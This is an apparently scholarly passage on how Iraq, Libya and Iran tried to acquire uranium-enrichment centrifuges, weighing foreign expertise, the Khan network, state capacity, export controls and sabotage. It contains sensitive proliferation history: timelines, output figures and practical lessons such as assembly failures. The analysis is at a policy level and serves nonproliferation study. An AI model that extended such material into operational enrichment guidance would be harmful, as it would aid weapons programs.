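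Schaab described the first attempt differently. In a statement to the German court, he said that he assembled the rotor at the end of a visit from April 8 to 25, 1990. The Iraqis had built the test stand themselves and were proud of it, but he thought it was poorly made. It could not hold a good enough vacuum, and the machine reached only about half the intended speed. Somebody then damaged the rotor by switching the machine off too abruptly.

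Both accounts could be right. Schaab's last known trip to Iraq ended on April 25, so he would not have seen later tests. The machine probably failed on its first run in April and first worked properly in the late spring or summer, after he had gone home. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* dates the trials of this design from mid-1988 to mid-1991. That range seems to include the design work, and it ends too late, because the team took the stands apart and hid them at the end of 1990.

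In the Green Left article, Stemmler estimated that a centrifuge would need five years of mechanical balancing to reach its design speed, then two more years of tests with uranium gas. His estimate for the balancing was clearly far too long, because the Iraqis had a machine running with gas less than two years after his first visit. The machine did not yet work very well. In one run at the end of 1990 it did about 70 percent of the separation that inspectors thought the design could achieve, and earlier results were worse.

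He may have had a motive for this. Stemmler also told interviewers that there was a "long distance from design to a practical machine". This sounds like an expert's opinion about tacit knowledge, but it was also an excuse, because if Iraq could never build a centrifuge, his help had done no harm. At other times he said he had improved the Iraqi design. Schaab's memory was not reliable either. He placed a visit from the German police in July 1988, before his work for Iraq began, though it almost certainly happened a year later.

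The Iraqis also had reasons to play down their work. In the first months of inspections they tried to hide as much of it as possible, according to the IAEA Bulletin, the magazine of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They disclosed most of the centrifuge program only after Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995, when they gave inspectors a huge collection of documents. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) mentions many drawings of centrifuge prototypes and describes a new Iraqi declaration of more than a thousand pages, with contradictions inspectors were still trying to resolve.

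Such papers are good evidence of which designs Iraq had and who supplied them, but weaker evidence of how well the machines ran or what the team could have done alone. By October 1997 the IAEA had a coherent picture of the nuclear program as a whole. But an IAEA text from early 2003, which the Acronym Institute republished, still listed the progress on centrifuges and the extent of foreign help among its open questions.

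### How the program ended

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United Nations responded with an embargo that stopped delivery of the remaining factory equipment, including a machine for making Schaab's type of rotor. Iraq's leadership ordered that a bomb be built within six months, using uranium reactor fuel the country already had. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the plan involved enriching some of the fuel further in a cascade of 50 centrifuges, and difficulties with the cascade were among the reasons the plan failed. The program was months behind schedule when the bombing began in January 1991.

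The bombs did not hit the main centrifuge sites, because nobody outside Iraq had found them. The embargo, Iraq's defeat and the inspections ended the program. Obeidi took reports, drawings and parts home for safekeeping, according to a review of *The Bomb in My Garden* in a CIA journal.

In 1998 Albright and Hamza warned, in an article for the Arms Control Association, that Iraq still had its nuclear staff and their experience. The regime tried to preserve both by moving scientists into related jobs, stopping them from leaving and later raising their pay. Yet the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq's ability to restart the program had steadily decayed since 1991. That fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about uninvention, which holds that skill fades without practice even when people keep the documents. But Iraq never tried to restart the program, so nobody can be sure how much ability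 it had lost.

### How fast Iraq was closing the gap

About 23 months passed between Stemmler's arrival in August 1988 and the first test with uranium gas. Progress sped up when the experts came, but the new design arrived with them and could have caused the speedup by itself.

The later history is more informative because the team had the drawings by then and was still stuck. It waited more than a year for usable rotors, until a man who had made them before made some. This looks like a shortage of skill, though switching to another material may also have helped. In April 1990 the same man attended a test of one of his rotors, which failed because of an Iraqi test stand. A few months later the Iraqis had the machine running, apparently without him. They seem to have needed experienced people and to have learned from them quickly.

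The experts also cost Iraq little. Stemmler received at least 150,000 German marks and Schaab's company about a million, including payment for the parts it made, while Iraq's enrichment work as a whole cost more than a billion dollars. If a government can find three such people willing to come, a lack of know-how is not much of a barrier to a first prototype.

A working plant is much harder to build than a single centrifuge, and Iraq had never run even two of the new machines together. Inspectors believed that by early 1991 the team was close to being able to build and operate one centrifuge with confidence, but not quite there. Any claim about what would have happened without the war therefore depends on how Iraq would have done at a stage it had not reached.

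The Case Studies conclude that Iraq would probably have had plants making enough material for several bombs a year by the mid-1990s. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) similarly concludes that Iraq would have had a small arsenal by then, though its estimate covers all of Iraq's enrichment methods. Iraq's official goal was to have 1,000 centrifuges in 1994, producing 10 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. Obeidi told Albright that this was unlikely before 1997 or 1998. Albright thought the Iraqi experts were too pessimistic, because they had no documents to support their view and a lot of foreign equipment had been on its way.

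Albright's own figures suggest that "several bombs a year" is too high for the mid-1990s. His maximal estimate assumes that the factory opened roughly on time, that Iraq could buy all the materials it needed, and that between a quarter and a half of the machines were good. On these assumptions, Iraq could have made enough material for 5 to 11 bombs a year by 2000. His figure for capacity in 1995 is about a sixth of that, or one or two bombs a year.

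This estimate depends heavily on the share of machines that work. Albright projects that the factory would have made 3,500 centrifuges by the end of 1995, of which 875 to 1,750 would have worked. If only one in ten had worked, Iraq would have had 350, enough for about one bomb every two and a half years. He also assumes that the machines would have lasted more than eight years, though he notes that they might not have lasted five. Nobody had data on either point because the factory never made a centrifuge.

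Iraq's electromagnetic program had been under way for years longer than its centrifuge program and used equipment that Iraq had chosen because it seemed easier. Even so, the first production machines kept breaking down after engineers installed them, and the plant was at least a year late by the time Iraq invaded Kuwait. Centrifuges would probably have run into similar delays. Iraq seems more likely to have had enough material for a first bomb in the second half of the 1990s than an arsenal by the middle of the decade. The material for that first bomb would have come eight to twelve years after the centrifuge program began, compared with the eight years that Union Carbide had estimated for a country like Egypt.

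## Case evidence from Libya, to 2003

Unlike Iraq, which wanted to make its own centrifuges, Libya tried to buy an entire enrichment plant. When its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up the program in December 2003, Libya had complete centrifuges, drawings, manuals and about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, but it had never enriched any uranium.

Most of the evidence comes from IAEA inspectors, whose fullest account is *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). The inspectors examined the equipment, took samples, and interviewed Libyan scientists and members of the Khan network. They saw few Libyan documents from the early years, and Libya said it had lost the others in repeated reorganizations. For much of the program's history, the inspectors therefore concluded only that Libya's account was "not inconsistent" with their findings,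 a phrase the IAEA uses to indicate lower confidence.

### A decade with a foreign expert

In 1973 Libya tried to buy 20 machines for electromagnetic separation from a French company, but the French government blocked the sale, according to the *Libya Nuclear Overview* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group. In the early 1980s a foreign expert, reportedly a former employee of a German firm, began designing a centrifuge with Libyan technicians at the Tajura research center near Tripoli. The expert stayed until 1992. Leftover parts show that the group experimented with two types of centrifuge, but Libya says neither ever worked.

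Libya's experience is evidence against the view that a centrifuge program mainly lacks an experienced person, because Libya had its expert for about ten years, whereas Iraq's German engineers were useful within months. We don't know how good Libya's expert was, but one specialist can't replace a workshop full of machinists. Libya was also losing chances to train its own people. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), 200 Libyans were studying in the United States until early 1983, when the US government banned the training of Libyans in nuclear science.

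A. Q. Khan first offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984. The senior official who met him turned him down because he judged, probably correctly, that Libya had neither the people nor the industry for it.

Libya changed its mind after further meetings between 1989 and 1991. In January 1991 it received some drawings and components of the L-1, though no complete machines, and set up a committee of scientists to evaluate them. The authorities felt they had overpaid. The United Nations imposed an embargo in 1992, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. The embargo clearly stopped work at this point, but Libya had already spent about ten years failing to build a centrifuge before there was any embargo.

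### What the Khan network delivered

Libya went back to the network in 1995. Deliveries began in June 1997, with 20 preassembled L-1 centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200. According to an IAEA report of May 2004, the parts did not include the rotors or the magnets. Libya could not have run any of the 200 without getting these elsewhere.

By October 2000 Libya had successfully tested a single L-1 centrifuge, without uranium. This had taken up to three years and four months, even though someone else had assembled the machine. Iraq took 23 months to get from European drawings to a test with uranium gas. Libya carried out two more successful high-speed tests in 2002, again without uranium.

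In late 2000 Libya also began installing three small cascades, of 9, 19 and 64 machines. None was complete in April 2002, when Libya decided to move the equipment for security reasons. The three cascades needed 92 centrifuges, and Libya had 20. It could have filled the cascade of 9 or the one of 19, but not both. The IAEA's August 2004 report mentions that some shipments contained L-1 rotor tubes, so Libya may have had a few more than 20 rotors. Still, a shortage of parts would be enough to explain most of the empty places, even if Libya had the necessary skill.

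Two sample L-2s, the more advanced type, arrived in September 2000. One was not fit for use with uranium gas, according to *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006). Libya nevertheless ordered 5,000 L-2s when it had only just managed to run one machine of the older type, or was still trying to. It later raised the order to 10,000. Albright and Hinderstein date the order to the late 1990s, but the IAEA's later chronology puts it after the samples arrived.

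The order covered nearly everything in a plant except the building. It included equipment for feeding gas into the cascades and drawing it off, as well as vacuum equipment, piping and drive systems. Each L-2 has roughly 100 different components, so the centrifuges alone came to about a million parts.

L-2 parts began arriving in large quantities in December 2002. A year later Libya had a great many of them but no rotating parts, so apart from the two samples, it did not have all the parts for a single L-2. In January 2004 inspectors found the L-2 components in unopened boxes.

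The missing parts were also the hardest to make. The network may have planned to send them last. But it had decided to make this order outside Pakistan, and it may have had the same trouble with rotors as the German firm that had tried to make them for Iraq. If so, Libya's plant was held up partly because the network itself lacked know-how.

### The turnkey offer

In a turnkey deal, the seller supplies a complete plant and the buyer only has to operate it. According to Albright and Hinderstein, the network promised Libya the centrifuge plant, a workshop for making more centrifuges, uranium hexafluoride and the means to produce it, designs for a nuclear weapon, and continuing technical help with problems assembling and running the plant. With 10,000 L-2 centrifuges, Libya could have made enough material for more than ten weapons a year.

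If the network had kept this promise, Libya would not have needed to learn how to make a rotor, at least at first. But someone would still have had to assemble the machines. At ten a day, which would have been fast for a team that had spent years on its first L-1, 10,000 centrifuges would have taken 1,000 working days, or about four years. After that the machines would have started to break, and if one percent had failed each month, Libya would have needed 100 replacements a month from the network or its own workshop.

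Most of the equipment for the workshop had arrived by late 2003, along with detailed manufacturing instructions for almost all the parts, but Libya had few machinists. The network offered training in several countries on subjects such as welding, quality control and computerized machining. A Swiss family provided some of it, and according to *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technology*, they had themselves depended on extensive technical help from Khan's people. But Libya told the IAEA that it received no practical training in assembling or operating a centrifuge.

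Libya appeared much better off. It had a computer disk with a full set of L-1 drawings and manuals for assembling and testing the machine, and another with similar material for the L-2, but it gained little from them. The IAEA was worried that so much of the network's information was in electronic form, because this made it easier to use and pass on.

It isn't clear when Libya received the disks, so its experience may not show that documents can't replace practice. Asmussen (2017), in *Unclear Physics*, a review of Braut-Hegghammer's book, asks how a country is supposed to assemble imported centrifuges with no instructions and no staff who have seen anything similar. If the first L-1s did come without manuals, Libya was short of explicit knowledge as well as tacit knowledge.

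In 1984 Libya had ordered a plant for processing uranium, which came in modules with no instructions for assembly or operation. Libya said it had also ordered equipment for making uranium hexafluoride, but that equipment never came. The Libyans did not assemble most of the modules until 1998, and they never processed any uranium with them.

A buyer in this position also can't judge the quality of the goods. Asmussen mentions that Libya lacked people who could tell which differences in quality mattered. An experienced engineer can measure a part and reject it, but Libya would have had to assemble a machine and see whether it ran, which was impossible with the L-2s because there were no rotors. The network could therefore send Libya poor parts with little risk, and anyone who wanted to sabotage the shipments, as Dennis suggests somebody might have, was unlikely to be discovered. At least one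 of the L-1 casings that Libya tested was second-hand and had been in use in the supplier's country until 1987. Montgomery even argues that the Khan network slowed proliferation.

Libya never had a finished centrifuge plant to test, so it is unfair of the physicist Jeremy Bernstein to write in The New York Review of Books that the Libyans could never get their turnkey plant to work. Albright and Hinderstein think Libya could have assembled the plant and been making significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by late in the decade if nobody had exposed the network. That seems optimistic, because Libya had not finished a cascade of nine machines. It could only have succeeded if the network had sent people to do much of the work, and it would then have depended on them to keep the plant running.

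### Braut-Hegghammer's comparison with Iraq

Braut-Hegghammer thinks the Libyan state was the program's main problem. For *Unclear Physics* (2016), she spent about a decade collecting documents and interviewing scientists, military officers, former officials, doctors, journalists and others from Iraq and Libya.

Her argument starts from the claim that dictators who govern personally have reason to fear strong institutions, because rivals could use them. Saddam Hussein broke the Iraqi state into competing agencies. Gaddafi went further in the 1970s, when he threw out the constitution, replaced ministries with revolutionary committees and declared Libya a "stateless state". This kept both men safe, but left nobody who could plan a complicated project, staff it and check whether it was working. Neither ruler knew any nuclear science, so they mostly left the work to scientists they had no good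 way of checking. The scientists reported selectively and, in Asmussen's summary, drifted into basic research that did little to advance a bomb.

Hymans blames leaders who bully their scientists, but Braut-Hegghammer found surprisingly little interference in Libya. In Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), she describes Libyan staff who stayed home because they disliked the commute or took second jobs because the pay was poor. Laboratories stood empty when the program was supposed to be growing. The regime could not easily fire anyone because it had so few scientists. Egyptian staff effectively went on strike in 1977 and apparently won better conditions.

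Her other examples have little to do with centrifuges. In the War on the Rocks article *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, she writes that telephones and photocopiers did not work, and that nobody knew how to repair expensive laboratory equipment when it broke. Staff left some equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of the Soviet research reactor. According to Bernstein, the IAEA sent instructors to teach nuclear physics and engineering, but they gave up because no one came to the lectures.

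She puts state capacity first because it can explain why two fairly similar regimes had such different results. Iraq and Libya both had oil money, a dictator who wanted the bomb, and foreigners willing to sell to him. But Iraq still had institutions, even if they quarreled, and its program improved after Hussein Kamel reorganized it. She thinks Iraq would probably have had a weapon in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait, and that Libya never came close. Weak institutions can also explain why Libya's other shortages lasted so long, since a government with oil money and thirty years should have been able to train machinists.

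The comparison is flawed because Iraq also had many more scientists. Asmussen notes that at independence Libya had no more than 20 university graduates and 94 percent of its people were illiterate. So Libya would have been behind Iraq even with equally good ministries. Kamel's reorganization doesn't separate the causes either, because he also brought in foreign help.

State capacity is only part of Braut-Hegghammer's explanation, and she has not always ranked it first. According to a summary of a 2017 seminar by the VCDNP, a disarmament research center in Vienna, her main reason was that neither leader made the bomb his top priority. These two explanations may be hard to separate. Asmussen suggests that both men could have strengthened their institutions if they had been willing to lose some control, but they apparently cared more about staying in power.

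Her case is strongest where Libya failed at ordinary tasks, such as repairing a photocopier or getting people to come to work. These tasks required no centrifuge expertise, and a program that can't do them will probably fail at harder ones.

### A bargaining chip, and the end of the program

Gaddafi may also have wanted the program as a bargaining tool. In a 2012 talk, summarized in Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich (2013), *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club*, Braut-Hegghammer said it served his purposes by bringing other states to the negotiating table. From 1995 he was buying centrifuges as insurance while trying to repair Libya's international standing. She notes in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* that Libya had offered during the 1990s to discuss its nuclear program with the United States. If the centrifuges were mainly something to trade away, it did not matter very much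 whether they worked.

If Libya meant the program as a bargaining chip, that would help to explain the unopened boxes. It might also explain why Libya says it never assessed the weapon designs it received in 2001 or 2002, which the IAEA found surprising. But Libya hid the program for years and moved equipment in 2002 to keep it secret, which would be odd if the program was meant for bargaining. An order for 10,000 machines also seems far larger than any negotiation required. Some officials allegedly made money from the black market deals, and they would have had a reason to keep buying whether or not the equipment was used. Different people in the regime probably wanted different things from the program.

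In early October 2003, American and British intelligence agencies worked with the German and Italian authorities to divert the *BBC China*, a German-registered ship, to Italy. It was carrying centrifuge parts from Malaysia to Libya by way of Dubai. An early report in the *Mail & Guardian* put the cargo at no fewer than 1,000 centrifuges, but Albright and Hinderstein describe it as parts. The authorities missed one container, which reached Libya in March 2004, after the program had ended. The Libyans reported it to the IAEA.

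The seizure gave Washington and London direct evidence of what Libya was buying. Their talks with Libya had already begun, before the invasion of Iraq that March. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of how the United States and Britain pressured Libya, argues that Washington first had to drop its aim of overthrowing Gaddafi. On December 19 Libya announced it was giving up its program.

Almost everyone who then described Libya's progress had a reason to exaggerate or minimize it. Diplomats quoted in OODA Loop's *Libya Never Got Nuclear Plans Off Ground* (2004) said the first inspections supported the IAEA's view that Libya was nowhere near a bomb. Some American and British officials thought it was much further along, and their governments had just taken credit for disarming it. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the head of the program both told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had been five years from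 a weapon, and Gaddafi himself claimed in 2009 that it had been close, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* (2011). Libyan officials who felt cheated by the deal would want to have given up something valuable. Braut-Hegghammer calls the five-year estimate unrealistic, and the equipment the IAEA found supports her view. But she also said in 2012 that Libya could have overcome several of its problems fairly quickly.

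### How much of this was missing know-how

The 10,000 L-2 centrifuges Libya ordered are not evidence about its skill, because it lacked the rotors, and even Urenco's best engineers could not have run the machines without them. Libya also stopped about three years after placing the order, too soon to call the plant late.

The 20 L-1s are better evidence. They were complete and the design had worked in Pakistan, but Libya was still slow to get even one running. A lack of tacit knowledge would explain this well, especially since nobody had shown the Libyans how to assemble or operate a centrifuge. But the machines were surplus or retired stock, the manuals may have come late, and we don't know how many people worked on them. No experienced team tried the same 20 machines, so we can't tell how long the work should have taken.

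Much of what Libya lacked was the ordinary competence of an industrial country. For much of the period from the early 1980s to 2003, hardly anyone in Libya was trying to close the know-how gap, so the whole period should not be counted as time spent on that effort.

Iran is a better test because it had more engineers than Libya but the same centrifuge design and supplier. Its scientists took delivery of some of the equipment that Libya had left in Dubai.

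## Case evidence from Iran, 1985 to 2026

Iran began with about as little as Libya, and after ten years it still had no reliable centrifuge. By 2021 it was running thousands, including models its own engineers had developed. Of the three countries, only Iran clearly closed the know-how gap, so its history can show how long that took and how the time was spent.

Most of the dates come from the IAEA, which relied heavily on what Iran told it, and Iran changed its story. In February 2003 Iran said that its research had begun only in 1997 and had relied on published literature, computer simulation and tests without uranium. The agency's enrichment specialists concluded from the work at Natanz, the main enrichment site, that nobody could have got so far from those sources alone. In August Iran admitted that it had started in 1985 and had bought drawings in about 1987, according to the IAEA's *Implementation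 of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). So the specialists were right that Iran had needed more than the open literature, but this doesn't show whether the drawings were enough.

### Three researchers

Nuclear contracts worth about $10 billion fell through after Iran's 1979 revolution. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), Iran then failed to buy reactors from several other countries, and in the mid-1980s it decided to get enrichment technology on the black market. The prime minister endorsed the plan in March 1987.

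How much Iran bought that year is still uncertain. According to the IAEA Bulletin, the Khan network's offer included a dismantled sample machine, drawings for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 centrifuges. Iran told the IAEA (2005) that it had received only drawings and some components from one or two dismantled machines. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) describes these first designs as incomplete.

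Iran says three researchers worked on the project for the next six years. They tried to understand how a centrifuge behaves, assemble one and make parts for it. No university helped them, and they did not ask the network about their technical problems. That is 18 person-years of work, which a team of 50 would do in about four months.

This looks more like low priority than a serious attempt that failed. Iran had a reason to make its secret program look small, and the IAEA found Iran's account of these years only "not inconsistent" with other evidence. But if Iran had employed a large team on centrifuges before 1993, inspectors would probably have found traces of more purchases from abroad.

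### The second purchase

According to Iran, the network approached an Iranian company with a new offer in 1993. The IAEA could not confirm who had approached whom, but it established that Libya had originally ordered most of the goods. The goods arrived in two shipments, in March 1994 and July 1996. Iran got parts for 500 centrifuges and another set of P-1 drawings, apparently a duplicate of the first.

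Some of the parts the network supplied were of poor quality. It gave Iran drawings of the better P-2 centrifuge in 1996 to make up for this, and replaced one type of component in 1997. Iranian officials met the network 13 times between 1994 and 1999, and some of the discussions were technical. Iran could therefore question people who knew the machine, but unlike Iraq, it apparently had no foreign engineer working alongside its team.

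Iran had trouble making parts and reliable machines until 1999. The IAEA believed this partly because it knew what Iranian staff had been asking the network. The program was also short of staff until 1997, and a Tehran university began theoretical and experimental studies for it in about 1998. In 1999 the team put uranium gas into a centrifuge for the first time.

That was 12 years after the first drawings arrived, whereas Iraq took 23 months. But Iran got there within about two years of giving the project more staff, roughly as long as Iraq needed with German experts on hand, so the comparison is weaker evidence for the value of on-site experts than it seems. The extra staff came before the successful tests, so neglect was probably a cause of the slow progress, as Hymans would argue, and not just a result of it. However, Iran had also received hundreds of machines' worth of parts, replacements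 for some of the bad ones, and several years of advice.

Two other Iranian projects are useful for comparison. The first was a laboratory that foreign scientists helped set up to separate isotopes with lasers. According to the IAEA's review of the laboratory's records, the equipment worked fairly well until 1994, when the foreign scientists finished their work and left. We would expect this if they had taken the necessary skill with them, but the laboratory may instead have run short of spare parts.

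The second project was a plant to make uranium hexafluoride. Iran had signed a turnkey contract for it, but the contract was canceled in 1997. Iran kept the engineering designs and built the plant itself, and by November 2007 the plant had produced about 266 tonnes of the gas. The IAEA's experts found it credible that Iran had worked essentially from the supplier's documents and its own experiments. Iranian chemists had already practiced the chemistry, making practically all of the important materials in the laboratory between 1981 and 1993. A chemical plant also tolerates more error than a spinning rotor does. Still, Libya had the equipment for a uranium plant and never processed anything with it, so documents can evidently help a great deal when the people reading them have done something similar.

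### From one machine to three thousand

Construction at Natanz began in 2001. Iran planned a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a main plant for more than 50,000, although it had not yet run 20 together. In 2002, the workshop in Tehran was feeding gas to at most 19 machines. The pilot plant received its first gas in June 2003, and by October engineers were finishing a cascade of 164 machines.

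Iran shut the cascade down in November 2003 under a temporary suspension it had negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. Cascade tests resumed in February 2006. The team completed the 164-machine cascade in March and enriched uranium with it in April. The main plant had two such cascades by early 2007 and 18, with 2,952 machines in total, by November.

The nineteen years between the first drawings and the first working cascade therefore divide up roughly like this:

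| Period | Length | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 to 1993 | 6 years | Three researchers |
| 1993 to 1997 | 4 years | New drawings and parts, but few staff |
| 1997 to November 2003 | 6 to 7 years | More staff, first gas test, first full cascade nearly finished |
| November 2003 to February 2006 | Just over 2 years | Suspension |
| February to April 2006 | 2 months | First full cascade finished and running |

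Iran worked seriously for only about seven of the nineteen years. That is within the range Union Carbide had guessed for countries like Brazil and Egypt, so Iran was not especially slow once it was trying. Seven years is probably a little too low, because the small team must have learned something before 1997. But nineteen years is too high an estimate of the time it takes to acquire the know-how, because it includes at least six years when hardly anyone was working on the problem and two when Iran had agreed to stop.

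### The story of the bare hands

The best-known example of tacit knowledge in any centrifuge program comes from Iran. According to Carrigan, a significant number of centrifuges went out of balance and destroyed themselves, and the engineers did not know why. They eventually found that technicians were assembling the machines with bare hands instead of fabric gloves, leaving tiny amounts of sweat and skin on the parts.

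Carrigan's source is a television interview that Gholam-Reza Aqazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, gave on April 12, 2006. Iran first enriched uranium in a full cascade that month, and he had good reason to say that Iranian engineers had solved the problem by themselves. His word is the only evidence for the story. Carrigan's version doesn't say when the failures happened or how many machines were wrecked. The engineers may also have identified the wrong cause, since the network had already supplied them with bad parts, which can unbalance a rotor too.

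Even if the story is entirely true, the missing knowledge was not very tacit, because an instruction to wear gloves fits in one sentence. It is the kind of detail that Collins's experts never thought to mention. One visit from an experienced assembler would probably have fixed the problem, but the Iranians fixed it without one. Carrigan estimates that they lost "probably weeks" of work.

Ten weeks would be about one percent of nineteen years. This problem matters much more as evidence if there were many like it. Fifty problems that each took five weeks would take nearly five years if the engineers solved them one at a time, and much less if they could work on several at once. We don't know how many there were. Aqazadeh presumably chose this one because it was easy to explain on television, so it may not be typical.

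### How well the IR-1 worked

Engineers measure a centrifuge's output in separative work units, which combine the amount of uranium processed with the degree of enrichment. Iran has claimed 2 to 3 units a year for the IR-1, its copy of the P-1. Voûte and Lincy estimate about 0.8, based on the production inspectors reported. *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program* (Glaser, Mian and colleagues, 2014) gives 0.7 to 1. By these estimates, the real output was between a quarter and a half of the claimed figure.

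The IR-1's low output matters a great deal for a country that says it wants to make reactor fuel. In May 2014 Iran had about 10,000 IR-1s running, with a combined capacity of 7,000 to 10,000 separative work units a year. Its one power reactor, at Bushehr, would need about 100,000 units a year. Supplying it would take at least 100,000 IR-1s, and the halls at Natanz have room for 50,000. Urenco's most modern centrifuge produces about 100 units a year, so about a thousand of them could supply the reactor.

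The first months of full-scale operation were even worse. In November 2007 the IAEA reported that Iran was feeding less gas into the main plant than the agency would expect for a plant of that design. Iran said it had reached 4.8 percent enrichment, while the highest level in the inspectors' samples was 4.0 percent.

Breakage is harder to estimate. The usual estimate is that Iran replaced up to a tenth of its IR-1s in a normal year. At the top of that range, a cascade of 164 would lose about 16 machines a year, or about one every three weeks, and a plant of 10,000 would need 1,000 new centrifuges a year to stay the same size. Iran could sustain these losses because by then it was making its own centrifuges.

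### Dividing the blame

The inherited design probably accounts for most of the low output. According to Glaser and colleagues, the P-1 is based on a machine that ran in a small Dutch pilot plant and never went into commercial use. Pakistan used it briefly and abandoned it in the mid-1980s, at about the time Khan's network sold it to Iran.

Iran's later work gives a rough check on this. The IR-2m, which Iran developed from the P-2, produces an estimated 3 to 4 units a year. Voûte and Lincy put the P-2 itself at 5 to 6. So a better design gave Iran four to five times the output of the IR-1, while Iran still fell short of the P-2 by between a fifth and a half. Some of the improvement must have come from experience, because the engineers had worked on centrifuges for years longer by then. But the IR-1 itself does not seem to have improved much with experience. Estimates of its output from 2014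 and 2021 are almost the same, although the second relies on past production figures and may not be independent of the first.

Inexperience better explains Iran's failures in the 1990s, when it had drawings and parts and still could not make reliable machines. But the parts were poor, so even an experienced team would have struggled with some of them. Iran may be able to settle this from its records by comparing machines built from imported parts with those built from its own, but it has not published such a comparison.

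Export controls did little to hold Iran back in the early years, because the network evaded them. They mattered more when Iran tried to buy in bulk. In 2002 a private contractor working on the P-2 bought 150 of one component from abroad and tried to order tens of thousands more, but the suppliers canceled. He made only seven rotors, so 150 was plenty for research, and the cancellation would have hurt only large-scale production. In 2011 a United Nations panel listed several items that Iran needed for its centrifuges but could not make. Voûte and Lincy think that trade restrictions did slow Iran down, especially on the more powerful centrifuges, but that the effect shrank as Iran learned to make more for itself.

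The evidence for political haste is circumstantial but quite good. Ali Akbar Salehi, who later ran the atomic energy organization, said in 2014 that a new centrifuge should work in a cascade for "probably two years" before mass production. Iran completed its first full IR-1 cascade in March 2006 and had two more in the main plant within about a year. It then added 16 more in roughly nine months. By Salehi's standard, Iran installed most of these machines before anyone could know how reliable they were, which may be why the plant ran below its expected rate in 2007. Inexperienced operators could also explain the shortfall, though a cautious government would have given them more time to learn.

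Stuxnet, a computer worm generally attributed to the United States and Israel, attacked the control systems at Natanz and became public in 2010. The usual estimate is that it destroyed about 1,000 IR-1s in late 2009 and early 2010, when Iran had roughly 8,700 installed. Iran would have replaced about that many in an ordinary year. The worm was a setback, but it came much too late to explain the program's first nineteen years, and it did not keep Iran from expanding. By May 2014 Iran's two enrichment plants had about 18,000 IR-1s, of which some 8,000 were idle. Iran was not short of centrifuges by then, although it might have reached that point sooner without the sabotage.

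The totals that people usually quote cannot separate these causes. A count of the machines Iran removed doesn't tell us whether they broke because of the design, a careless technician or a worm, and some may not have broken at all. Average output has the same problem. Failure rates over time would be more useful:

- If the rate starts high and falls as the same technicians gain practice, inexperience is the likely cause.
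- A rate that stays high for years, whoever assembles the machines, points to the design.
- Sabotage of the control systems should produce a sudden jump in the cascades that those systems run, and nowhere else.
- Haste should show up as worse results from machines that Iran installed in a hurry than from identical ones that it tested first.

Pakistan's results with the P-1 would help too, because they would show what an experienced team could get out of the same design. Without such figures, any percentage split among the causes would be a guess. The dates suggest, though, that low priority caused the most delay before 1997, that missing skill and bad parts both mattered in the years up to 1999, and that the weak design mattered most once the plant was running.

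### The later machines

Iran did no work on the P-2 drawings for about six years. The reasons its officials gave included a shortage of professional staff, changes in management, continuing trouble with the P-1 and Iran's inability at the time to make such a machine. In 2004 the IAEA doubted this account because the contractor who took over the drawings in early 2002 had modified the design so quickly that inspectors suspected earlier, hidden work. By 2007 they had found no credible sign of purchases for such work, and they accepted that Iran's account of the declared work was consistent with their findings.

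The contractor's quick progress has a simpler explanation. He decided that Iran could not make one difficult part of the original rotor, so he switched to a shorter, subcritical rotor that did not need it. Iran tested two subcritical models at Natanz in 2008. A year later it was testing the IR-2m, a longer machine that did need a part of this kind. During those seven years, Iranian workshops had evidently learned to make the part or found a way to get it.

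Voûte and Lincy's dates for the main models, together with the IAEA's date for the first IR-1 tests at Natanz, are as follows:

| Model | First tests at Natanz | First full cascade | First used for production |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 |
| IR-2m | 2009 | 2011 | 2020 |
| IR-4 | 2009 | 2013 | 2021 |
| IR-6 | 2013 | By 2021 | 2021 |

Experience alone did not determine how long each new model took. The IR-2m went from first tests to a full cascade in under three years, but the later IR-6 took about eight.

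Part of the reason is that some of the time is spent waiting for machines to fail, which skill can't shorten much. An expert can tell a team what to look for, but not how long a new design will last. Suppose that a tenth of the machines fail each year. An engineer watching one centrifuge would wait about ten years, on average, to see it fail. A cascade of 164 running for two years should produce about 33 failures, which is enough to show which parts cause trouble.

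Politics explains much of the rest of the delay. Iran had installed six full cascades of IR-2ms in the main plant by August 2013 but did not enrich uranium with them. That November it agreed with six other countries to limit its program while they negotiated. The resulting 2015 agreement let Iran keep testing its advanced centrifuges as long as it did not accumulate enriched uranium from them. The seven-year gap between the first IR-2m cascades in the main plant and their first use in production is therefore almost no evidence about Iranian skill.

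The 2015 agreement limited what Iran could produce much more than what its engineers could learn. In January 2017, while the agreement was in force, they started testing a larger model, the IR-8, with uranium gas. Iran began to abandon the limits in 2019, the year after the United States withdrew. It had IR-2ms in production by November 2020, and by the following spring IR-4s and IR-6s were producing uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. In August 2021 Iran had more than 1,000 IR-2ms and more than 500 IR-4s installed. A ban on testing might have slowed this progress, though inspectors would have found such a ban harder to check.

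Iran was using the new machines to enrich uranium in quantity, so it had clearly got from a design to a working product. This does not prove that the machines were good. Voûte and Lincy warn that a later generation is not necessarily much more reliable than an earlier one, and Iran has overstated its machines' output before. It may also have put the new machines into production partly to strengthen its position in negotiations.

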